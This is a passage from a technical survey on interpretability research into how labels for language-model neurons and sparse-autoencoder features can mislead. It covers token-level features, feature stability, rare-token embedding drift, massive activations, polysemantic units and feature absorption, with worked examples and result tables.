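$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{w}_{t} ,$$

where **w**ₜ is the vector for the current token *t*. The table supplies what the token alone predicts, so the features can represent the context. With it, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token presented without context. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features per dictionary by hand, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average for a TopK dictionary rose from 1.7 to 3.0, though 20 features is a small sample.

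Another approach is to train the autoencoder on activations averaged over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on individual tokens, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Token Scale*. They sampled 1,000 features at random and looked at ten strong examples of each. A feature passed if at least six examples shared a concept that no simple rule about wording or punctuation could explain. The pass rate was 17.2% for an ordinary token-level dictionary and 34.8% for one trained on averages. Features with no clear pattern also failed, so the token-level features that failed were not all word detectors.

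### Do frequent features return in another training run?

Researchers can also check which features a dictionary learns reliably by retraining it from different random starting values. Song and colleagues did this with TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M and paired the features from different runs. They measured how similar the paired directions were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning at right angles.

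| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average similarity to the match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Similar directions also received similar labels. On a scale from 1 to 10, a language model rated the agreement between labels at 8.3 on average for the most similar pairs and 1.7 for the least similar. A label on a frequent feature is therefore more likely to describe something that would also appear in a second run.

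Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2. Stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, fired on 0.44% of tokens on average. Unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5%, fired on 0.18% and were more superficial. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of the unstable features' labels and 11.3% of the stable features' labels, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. Preferring frequent features is therefore not simply the same as preferring superficial ones, since a feature that detects a fragment such as "gu" at the start of a word is superficial but fires rarely.

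Paulo and Belrose found more mixed results when they compared nine dictionaries for another part of Pythia-160M. The features that fired most often were in all nine, and those that fired least often tended to be in only one. But in between, many features found in only one dictionary fired more often than features found in all nine. Frequency therefore helps predict which features recur, but leaves much unexplained.

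### False labels and modest labels

Whether a word-level label is a mistake depends on what the unit does on other examples. The label "the word 'that'" is false for the invented neuron above, because the neuron's average value is lower on "that" than on "harbor". Its top examples contained "that" only because they came from the extreme end of 100,000 draws. Looking at a few random occurrences of "that" would show the problem. For a feature that fires on "the" only in mathematical prose, like those that Bricken and colleagues found, "the" is the correct token, but the label should also mention the context. A feature that fires on one word wherever it occurs, and on little else, should be labeled with that word.

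In that last case, the mistake is to choose a broader label. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates labels from a feature's direction instead of its examples, describes a feature whose most activated token is always "forever", in varied contexts. Neuronpedia labeled the feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method labeled it "forever". The longer label implies that the feature should also fire on "eternal" and "permanent". If it doesn't, "forever" is the better label.

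Cho and colleagues give a similar example from two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Each has a feature in layer 3 that detects "operatorname", a command for typesetting the names of mathematical functions. One feature is labeled "the string operatorname" and the other "mathematical operators and functions". Among features in GPT-2 Small that passed the researchers' strict test for detecting a single word, 64% had a Neuronpedia label that contained the word.

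That strict test requires the strongest token's value to exceed the next by a wide margin, and one word, counting its variants, to fill at least 60% of the top 20. Only 364 of 294,912 features (0.12%) passed, and 91% of those were in the first layer. Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate of 35–45% is hundreds of times higher because they also counted features that respond to common tokens among other things. A claim about how many features "just detect tokens" is therefore hard to interpret unless it defines the phrase.

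Most of the words with their own feature were of medium frequency. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 66.5% of the single-word features were for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, and 5.7% were for the top 1,000. About 2.4% of the tokens in the middle group had their own feature, compared with 1.9% of the top 1,000 and 0.2% of the rarest 40,000. Frequency seems to help a token get its own feature only up to a point. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model can represent very common function words through their context instead.

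### What happens when a single-word feature is removed?

The autoencoder could learn a feature that detects one word even if the model doesn't use that feature. Cho and colleagues tested this by deleting features whose direction closely matched the vector that represents a particular token at the model's input. Wherever such a feature fired, they subtracted its contribution from the model's activations and ran the remaining layers. They then recorded the change in the word's logit, the raw score that determines how likely the model is to produce the word next. As controls, they deleted features of similar strength that do not detect a single word.

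In 178 of 208 layers, deleting the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting the controls. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are public collections of dictionaries. BatchTopK is an autoencoder design that limits the number of active features across a batch.

| Model and dictionary | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 |
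| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 |

Most of these effects are consistent but tiny. If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.0024 lowers the odds of the word by about 0.24%. Llama is the exception, with a median reduction of 31%. The test also covers only part of what a feature might do, because it measures the score for the word coming next at a position where the feature has already fired.

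In the Gemma models, the effect generally grew with depth. For Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last. In Gemma 2 9B, it was about −0.2 in the first two layers, no stronger than −0.043 in the next 15, and strongest in layer 39, at −0.616. Llama did not follow this pattern. Its strongest average effect, −1.828, was in layer 1, and the averages for layers 2 to 29 were between −0.28 and −0.99. In the two smaller Gemma models, deletions in early layers did more indirect damage, disrupting later layers 4 to 16 times as much as late deletions did.

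Part of the effect seems to come from how close a feature's direction is to the word's input vector. In a further test, Cho and colleagues used the other features with the closest directions to that vector as controls. In layer 1 of Llama, deleting these controls lowered the logit by 1.318 on average, compared with 1.908 for the single-word features. The single-word features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested this way.

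The importance of a word's feature also depends on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues matched features for the same tokens in two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, deleted each feature, and counted how many later layers the deletion disrupted. The counts roughly agreed for 93% of code and mathematics pairs, but for only 29% of function-word pairs. In layer 22, deleting the feature for "al", as in "et al.", changed the logit by −0.38 in one dictionary and −2.72 in the other. The label "the word 'al'" would fit both features, but the model's output depends much more on the second.

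## What do rare words do to the strongest activations?

A rare token has few chances to reach an extreme value, so frequency alone should keep it off most lists of top examples. But training can push the vectors of unrelated rare tokens in nearly the same direction, and a unit that responds to that direction could fire strongly on tokens that share only their rarity. Researchers have good evidence that the vectors drift this way, though they disagree about the cause. The claim that this drift affects feature labels is mostly inference.

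### How rare tokens drift together

At the end of a language model, a vector **h** represents the context, and every token *i* in the vocabulary has an output embedding **w**ᵢ, a vector of the same length. The model computes each token's logit as ⟨**h**, **w**ᵢ⟩ and converts the logits into probabilities *p*ᵢ. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, *L* = −ln *p*_y, where *y* is the token that actually came next. The gradient for each output embedding is

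$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_i} = \big(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]\big)\,\mathbf{h} ,$$

where **1**[*i* = *y*] is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves embeddings against the gradient. The correct token's embedding therefore moves towards **h**, and every other embedding moves away from it, in proportion to the token's predicted probability.

Take a vocabulary of 11 tokens and 220 training positions. One common token comes next 200 times, and ten rare tokens come next twice each. The embeddings start at zero, so every token has probability 1/11, and the learning rate is so small that this hardly changes. The pushes on each token then add up to 220/11 = 20 times the average context vector, **h̄**. Leaving out the learning rate, a rare token whose own contexts average **h**ᵢ moves by

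$$2\,\mathbf{h}_i - 20\,\bar{\mathbf{h}} .$$

Suppose **h̄** has length 1, and **h**ᵢ = **h̄** + **a**ᵢ, where the **a**ᵢ also have length 1 and are at right angles to **h̄** and to each other. Each rare token's embedding ends up at −18**h̄** + 2**a**ᵢ. The cosine similarity between any two of these embeddings is 18²/(18² + 2²), or 0.988, so they are only 9 degrees apart, even though the tokens' typical contexts are 60 degrees apart.

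The example is exaggerated, because the push weakens as a token's probability falls. The pushes and pulls have equal total weight once the model's average probability for a token matches the token's frequency, which doesn't happen for a token that never occurs.

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, analyzed this extreme case first. They proved that if some direction has a negative inner product with every context vector, the best embedding for an unseen token lies infinitely far along such a direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the context vectors, the smallest convex region containing them all, excludes the origin. They argue that layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, makes this very likely. Nearly all training sentences contain neither of two given rare words, so the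 two embeddings have almost the same objective and should end up close together. The proofs hold all other parameters fixed, whereas real training changes them too.

In one English–German translation model, almost every pair of word embeddings had positive cosine similarity, so the embeddings formed a narrow cone. Embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method, were spread around the origin.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the role of rare tokens in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*. They trained a six-layer model on Wikipedia text and found that the embeddings of the rarest 20% of the vocabulary drifted away first, followed by the rest. They then repeated the training with the rare tokens' embeddings frozen at their starting values. Their isotropy score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the embeddings favor no direction. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

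| Training | Isotropy | Perplexity, frequent tokens | Perplexity, rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.293 | 16.58 | 814 |
| Rare embeddings frozen | 0.739 | 16.48 | 3,018 |
| Without pushes from contexts of rare tokens | 0.317 | 16.61 | 645 |

Freezing the rare embeddings made the whole vocabulary much more even, but the model then predicted rare tokens badly. The last row shows that most of the harm comes from contexts in which a non-rare token comes next, which are also the most numerous, rather than from those in which another rare token does. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues reduced the unwanted pushes according to each token's rarity. Isotropy rose from 0.377 to 0.813 and rare-token perplexity fell from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51.

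### Are rare tokens the whole cause?

Narrow cones also appear in models that have no rare words. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured the average cosine similarity between hidden vectors and found that models that read and predict characters or bytes were at least as anisotropic, or uneven in direction, as models that predict words or parts of words. In three speech models, the average similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Several image transformers also had narrow cones, but two did not, and most convolutional image networks, which don't use attention, had none.

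Godey and colleagues attribute the cone to self-attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different positions. During BERT training, the vectors that determine attention drifted along shared directions as attention became more concentrated on a few tokens. This is strong evidence that rare tokens aren't the only cause. It doesn't contradict the freezing experiment, because that experiment measured the embedding table and Godey and colleagues measured vectors inside the network.

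For the embedding table, more recent work suggests that the optimizer is the cause. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, observed that the gradients in the equation above sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent can't move the average embedding. In the 11-token example, the common token moves 180 units along **h̄** and the ten rare tokens each move 18 units in the opposite direction, so the movements sum to zero.

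Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to token frequency. In the example, the common token is 100 times as frequent as each rare one, so Adam makes the rare tokens' moves ten times larger relative to the common token's. Each of the ten rare tokens now moves 180 units, as far as the common token does, and the average embedding shifts. Using one shared average for all tokens removed most of this shift. In nine small training setups, isotropy rose from 0.10–0.44 to 0.83–0.98.

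Adam explains why the whole vocabulary shifts, but in the example the rare tokens cluster even under plain gradient descent. The two effects also affect predictions differently. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) point out in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that subtracting the average from every output embedding changes all the logits by the same amount and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. The common shift can therefore dominate similarity measurements without affecting which token the model predicts. A rare token's displacement relative to common tokens, however, lowers that token's probability.

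Other work suggests that frequency is one influence among several. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) measured how much better models judge grammar when the correct sentence contains the more common words. The gap was as large as 13.7 percentage points, and models with larger gaps tended to be more anisotropic. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, found that training gradients concentrate in a few directions that can be extracted from the model's activations. They also found that, late in training, the embeddings of rare tokens move more than those of common tokens. The correlation between log frequency and this movement was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, but −0.2 and 0.1 in two versions of EuroBERT, a multilingual model.

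The size of the effect also varies greatly between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the embedding tables of six modern models and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic. A result from one model's embeddings may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

### From a shared direction to a label

The 11-token example shows how the drift might mislead someone labeling a unit. Suppose the unit mainly detects the meaning represented by **a**₁, but its direction also leans slightly towards the rare tokens: 0.95**a**₁ − 0.3**h̄**. The rare token with the right meaning scores 0.95 × 2 + 0.3 × 18 = 7.3, and the other nine rare tokens, whose meanings are unrelated, score 5.4 each. A common word with twice as much of the right meaning, at 4**a**₁, scores only 3.8. The top ten would contain one relevant token and nine irrelevant ones.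 A person might dismiss the unit as meaningless, while an explainer might give it a false theme such as "technical terms". Some statistics for choosing label words are also biased towards rare tokens, which would make the error worse.

How often this happens depends partly on the model's design. Some models use a single table for input and output embeddings, so the drifted vectors also enter the first layer. In models with separate tables, the loss changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text, so the derivation doesn't apply to input embeddings. In either design, later layers mix in context, which may weaken the shared direction before it reaches the unit.

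The embeddings of tokens that hardly occur in training should drift furthest. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) searched many models' vocabularies for such under-trained tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", which can trigger unwanted behavior. But tokens missing from the training data will probably be missing from a labeling corpus too, so moderately rare tokens are more likely to distort labels, even if their embeddings drift less.

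The closest direct evidence comes from studies of how neurons affect the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified "token frequency neurons" in the last layer of Pythia 410M by fixing each neuron at its average value and measuring how the predictions changed. One of them, neuron 23.417, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. The model otherwise favors common tokens too much, so this brings its predictions closer to the tokens' overall frequencies.

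Liu, Wang and Li (2025) used the same kind of intervention on GPT-2 and Pythia models in *Distributed Specialization*. About 1% of last-layer neurons had an unusually large effect on the prediction of rare tokens, and no comparable group stood out for common tokens. These neurons also tended to vary together. Liu and colleagues excluded the very rarest tokens, for which the drift should be strongest, because they behaved inconsistently.

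Both studies show that some neurons affect rare and common tokens differently. But a label describes what makes a neuron fire, and a neuron that promotes rare words does not necessarily fire on them. Evidence from dictionaries is also mixed, because the less common tokens that share a feature in Dooms and Wilhelm's study usually have similar meanings, which the drift alone would not produce. The claim that rare-word degeneration corrupts labels is therefore plausible but inferred. A direct test would remove the shared direction from the activations and check whether unrelated rare tokens disappear from the top examples.

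### Features that rarely fire

A feature can fire rarely even when it responds to a common word, as features for "the" in mathematical prose do. The explainer still has few examples of such a feature firing.

A feature that fires once per million tokens has about ten examples in a corpus of 10 million. All ten go into the "top 20", however weak they are. If six fit the label, the estimated precision is 60%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 31% to 83%. Another corpus of the same size could easily lead to a different label.

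Less active features are also less likely to reappear when researchers retrain a dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect label scores among stable features, which do reappear, as among unstable ones. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy from their labels alone. Deleting unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less, even when the team deleted four times as many to compensate for their lower firing rates.

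Different training runs found different unstable features, but as a group these covered much the same region of the activation space in each run, so they were not simply noise. A label on one of them may describe a real pattern that another run would divide up differently. These features fired about 1,800 times per million tokens on average, so a shortage of examples can't be the main reason they were unstable.

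In an independent replication of Bricken and colleagues' dictionary for a one-layer model, about 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 and formed a separate cluster from the rest. Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder direction (97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average), but their decoder directions varied widely. On one input, 95% of them fired at once.

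Thousands of supposedly separate features could therefore be labeled from many of the same top examples, much as a few outlier sentences dominated the lists for BERT. The replication found no clear meaning in the shared direction, and the cluster contributed little to reconstruction. Retraining from a different random start produced nearly the same direction (similarity 0.96), so the direction probably reflects something about the model. But forcing the features away from that direction produced another cluster with a new shared direction.

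One proposed explanation is that these features are useless and will eventually stop firing, because the sparsity penalty weakens them whenever they fire. Nothing in the replication connects them to rare words. The cluster was also much smaller in Bricken and colleagues' own dictionary, at 7% of features, and a dictionary for a two-layer model had few such features.

### Massive activations

Large outliers can also come from the way a model handles certain positions in the text. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first. They help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention largely regardless of their content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations along a single direction.

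An autoencoder can reconstruct that direction in many ways. To produce the vector (10, 0), it could use one feature with direction (1, 0) and value 10, or two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with value 6.25, because their second components cancel. A TopK autoencoder limits the number of active features but not their values, so training doesn't favor the first solution as long as both fit within the limit.

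Different training runs therefore produce different combinations. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they deleted each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Adding a penalty on the size of the values, which favors the single-feature solution (10 against 12.5 in the example), raised the share of matched top features from 6.4% to 94.9%.

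The same direction can make a dictionary look far more accurate than it is. For Qwen 2.5 7B, dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The team's main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of matched top features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The remedy also improved many labels. For the 100 most important features in Pythia 1.4B, the team measured how well a label separated activating passages from random inactive ones, where 0.5 is chance. The average score rose from 0.551 to 0.732 with one pair of explainer and scorer, and from 0.669 to 0.743 when the two models swapped roles. Scores also rose in GPT-2 and Qwen but fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

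For an existing dictionary, a simpler option is to exclude features that align noticeably with the dominant direction from the importance ranking. This excluded at most 4% of features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 had a match in another run. Dropping the first token of each text is even simpler but doesn't always work. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

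## What goes wrong when a unit or a word has several meanings?

Many units respond to more than one thing. In BERT, annotators found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across four corpora. A single label can fit every example the explainer was given and still describe such a unit badly, because the strongest examples come from the concept that activates the unit most strongly, which may not be the one that activates it most often. When a word has several senses, the label may also be wrong about whether the unit responds to the word's spelling or to one of its meanings.

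### How one concept fills the list

Suppose a unit fires 10,000 times in a corpus. Concept A causes 1,000 of these firings, and their values follow a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. Concept B causes the other 9,000, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.

To reach the top 20, a firing needs a value of about 8.05. About 2% of A's firings, or 20, are that strong. That threshold is 5.05 standard deviations above B's mean, and only one B firing in 4.6 million exceeds it. Only about one top-20 list in 500 would therefore include an example of B. A reader going further down the list would typically see about 200 examples of A before the first B. The label "A" fits all 20 top examples, but its precision across all firings is 10%.

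B can't make up for its lower mean by firing more often, as "that" did against "harbor", because the gap between the means is twice as large here. B would need about 200 million firings to fill half of the top 20.

At a value of *x*, the share of firings that A causes is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+9\,e^{\,13.5-3x}} .$$

| Value | Share of firings caused by A |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 33% |
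| 6 | 91% |
| 7 | 99.5% |

B accounts for 82% of the unit's total activation (about 27,000, compared with about 6,000 for A) as well as 90% of its firings. So even if a single strong firing affects the model more than a weak one, the label should not describe only the strong firings.

Some real neurons resemble this example. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined neurons in a Llama model and found that the activation values for each concept formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with limited overlap between concepts. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports more mixing, with a neuron's categories overlapping across activation levels, but also describes the very highest activations as less mixed. The two findings differ on the middle of the range, but under either one, the top 20 activations would make a neuron look more specific than it is.

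### PRISM and several labels per unit

An obvious remedy is to give a unit more than one label. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this in four steps:

1. Run web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens, and average the unit's activation over each excerpt.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of these averages.
3. Convert each excerpt into a vector with a separate text-embedding model, and sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means, a method that needs the number of clusters in advance.
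4. Show the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster to Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the most active tokens in brackets, and ask for a short label.

OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but the neuron received labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

PRISM gives every unit five labels, so it can't be used to count how many units have several concepts. Instead, Kopf and colleagues measured how similar a unit's five labels were to each other. Dictionary features from Gemma Scope had the most similar labels at every depth tested. Labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were often about as dissimilar as labels picked at random from different neurons. Similarity did not consistently rise or fall with depth.

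The team tested each label by having Gemini write ten texts for it and comparing the unit's average activation on those texts with its average on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score is the probability that a text written for the label activates the unit more than an unrelated text does, so 0.5 is chance. The test covered about 60 units per model.

| Units | Best of five PRISM labels | Average of the five | Earlier single label |
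|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small dictionary features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope dictionary features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column, which the paper emphasizes, unfairly compares the best of five labels with a single label. When the team gave GPT-2 XL neurons other neurons' labels, the best of five still scored 0.65, slightly above the earlier method's 0.64. It is fairer to compare that 0.65 with the 0.85 scored with the neurons' own labels, which suggests that at least one of PRISM's five labels usually fits a GPT-2 XL neuron well. The average PRISM label is no better than the earlier method's label.

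For dictionary features, even the best label did little better than chance. Kopf and colleagues take this as further evidence against the claim that dictionaries are easier to interpret, but their test seems poorly suited to units that rarely fire. If a feature fires on only one of 512 tokens, its activation averages out to almost nothing. The formula also counts a tie as a failure, even when the feature stays at zero on both texts, which may be why one average is below 0.5.

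### Five clusters, and clusters of what?

PRISM's most obvious weakness is that it uses five clusters for every unit. A unit with one meaning gets five versions of the same label, as happened with a neuron for units of time, but this is harmless because the similarity measure reveals it. A unit with two meanings causes more trouble, because k-means has to split at least one of them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) studied an image network and found that most neurons with separable meanings were best described by two or three clusters, and very few by four or five. Language models may differ, but five is probably too many for some units and too few for others.

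The clusters also group excerpts by topic, which may be unrelated to why the unit fired. A neuron that fires on dates in any text could produce clusters for recipes, court cases and football. The bracketed tokens help the explainer identify what the clusters have in common, but they don't change how the excerpts are grouped. Some of PRISM's labels for GPT-2 XL, such as "Infants, food, and crafting", read like lists of the topics in a mixed cluster.

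An alternative is to group firings by their causes. For each firing of a unit in an image model, *DUNE* (2026) records how much each unit in the previous layer contributed, and clusters these lists of contributions with a method that determines the number of clusters automatically. If a unit fires on dogs, violins and oceans, different earlier units should drive it in each case, which would give three clusters. On text, this approach would group a recipe with a court case if the same earlier units had detected a date in both.

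PRISM reaches further down the activation range when the unit fires less often. Suppose the 10,000 firings in the mixture example are each in a different excerpt, in a corpus of 100,000 excerpts. The top 1% then contains about 825 excerpts for A and 175 for B, so B would probably get a label, although it would look like the minor concept. If the corpus has only 10,000 excerpts and the unit fires in all of them, the top 1% is 100 excerpts, practically all for A.

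Kopf and colleagues also applied PRISM to other parts of the activation range in GPT-2 XL. Labels from the top quarter scored 0.85 (best of five), the same as labels from the top 1%. Labels from the lower three quarters scored 0.69–0.74, not far above the 0.65 for other neurons' labels. But the test gives higher scores to concepts that activate a neuron strongly, so a label for a concept that activates it less strongly would score lower even if it were correct.

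Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) count the concepts per neuron in *NeuronScope*. They had GPT-4o describe the examples that activated a neuron most strongly, split the descriptions into single conditions, and clustered those conditions without fixing the number of clusters in advance. Neurons averaged 4.5–5.5 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2.2–2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 2.3–2.4 in Qwen3 4B.

These figures cover the 200 most frequently active neurons in each chosen layer, which may well be less specific than other neurons. The method also clusters descriptions rather than texts, so it can count one concept more than once. For example, one Llama neuron received three labels: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions or events, and towns anywhere in the world. Each label is a broader version of the one before it, so all three may be guesses at one concept.

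### One spelling, several senses

A unit that responds to a single word can still get a wrong label if the word is ambiguous. If a unit fires equally strongly on every occurrence of "bank", in a corpus where 95% of them are about finance, its top 20 activations will include no riverbanks 36% of the time, and at most one 74% of the time. An explainer would probably write "financial institutions". That label has 95% precision, so it will do very well in most tests, but it will mislead anyone who relies on the unit to distinguish financial banks from riverbanks.

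The opposite mistake is to label a unit "the word 'bank'" when it fires on that word only where it means a riverbank. The label is too broad, like "the word 'stop'" in the earlier example, because the unit fires on only 5% of the word's occurrences.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether dictionary features distinguish between a word's meanings. It uses 1,112 pairs of sentences from an existing dataset. The sentences in each pair share a word that is a single token in GPT-2 Small. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" refers to outer space in a sentence about astronauts and to a gap in "the space between his teeth".

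For each sentence, the team found the dictionary feature with the highest value on the shared word. If the dictionary distinguishes senses, the two sentences should have the same top feature when the meanings match and different ones when they don't. The main measures are:

- *Recall*, the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature.
- *Specificity*, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features.
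- *Precision*, the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning.
- *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

No single measure is enough to evaluate a dictionary. A dictionary that activated features at random would have a specificity of almost 1 and a recall of almost 0. One that always activated the same feature for a given spelling would have a recall of 1, a specificity of 0 and an F1 of 0.67. Both would have an accuracy of 50%.

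### Do dictionary features follow the sense?

Public dictionaries did poorly on the test.

| Dictionary for | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 30% | 52% |

In Gemma 2 2B, the two sentences had the same top feature in 74% of same-meaning pairs and 70% of different-meaning pairs. With 556 pairs of each kind, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The GPT-2 dictionary distinguished some senses, but 62% of its different-meaning pairs shared a top feature. A label that named only one sense for such a shared feature would be wrong for one of the two sentences.

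Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries on GPT-2 Small. Enlarging a dictionary from 8 to 64 times the size of the layer raised accuracy from 60% to 67% in layer 4, and doubling it again didn't raise accuracy further. They then compared the activation functions ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU, which sets every value below a threshold to zero. In layer 4, the F1 score was 0.76 for ReLU, 0.66–0.67 for the main version of JumpReLU and 0.62–0.66 for TopK. ReLU also scored highest in layer 6. They conclude that designs with a better balance of reconstruction and sparsity don't necessarily represent meaning better.

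Only ReLU shows a clear gain in F1 over the 0.67 that a pure spelling detector would score. One JumpReLU dictionary had a recall of 99.5% and a precision of 50.0%, almost exactly what a spelling detector would get. However, F1 understates the performance of the TopK dictionary with 384 active features, which had the highest precision in layer 4, at 69%, but scored lower on F1 because its recall was only 62%.

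These dictionaries were also unusually dense, with an average of 531 features active at once in the ReLU version and over 700 in the JumpReLU versions, whereas many public dictionaries have fewer than 100. By default, the team trained them on sentences from the dataset the test was built from. The ranking may therefore not apply to the dictionaries used for most published labels.

Specificity began to rise at about the sixth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. It was much higher for dictionaries trained on the output of attention than for those trained on other parts of the same layer. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the model separates senses gradually and that attention contributes. That is plausible, since attention adds context to a word's vector. But the attention dictionary also had a lower F1, and less consistent features would raise specificity too, as the random dictionary shows.

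The test uses only the strongest feature, so it can't rule out that a weaker one represents the word's sense. A dictionary might represent "space" in a sentence about astronauts with a strong feature for the word and a weaker one for astronomy. The word feature would then respond to one spelling, so it would not be polysemantic, and "the word 'space'" would be the right label.

Some top features do match the word's sense. The feature for outer space promoted the tokens "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the feature for a gap promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

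### Feature absorption

Sparse autoencoders can also introduce an error that neurons don't have. A feature may fit its label on every example yet fail to fire on other cases that the label covers, because a more specific feature fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this problem "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

Feature absorption arises when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short" should activate both on that word. Suppose the two concepts have directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word contains one unit of each. Using both features gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions can represent the same vector with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The autoencoder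 can therefore reduce its loss by building "starts with S" into the "short" feature and leaving the general feature at zero on that word. Training a TopK autoencoder favors the combined feature for a similar reason, because it uses one of the K places instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues showed this with four artificial concepts, one active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer concepts occurred only with the common one, the common concept's feature stopped firing when both were present, and the rarer concept's feature became the sum of the two concepts' directions.

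They found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which detects variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction aligns with "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as feature 6510's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of that information.

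The team checked that the model uses this information by prompting it for the word's first letter and deleting one feature at a time. Deleting feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, deleting the feature no longer had a significant effect.

The natural label for feature 6510, "starts with S", is therefore too broad, and the natural label for feature 1085, "the word 'short'", leaves out part of what the feature does. The first is a sensitivity problem. Feature 6510 doesn't fire on some words that fit its label, so no sample of its firings, strongest or random, can reveal the problem.

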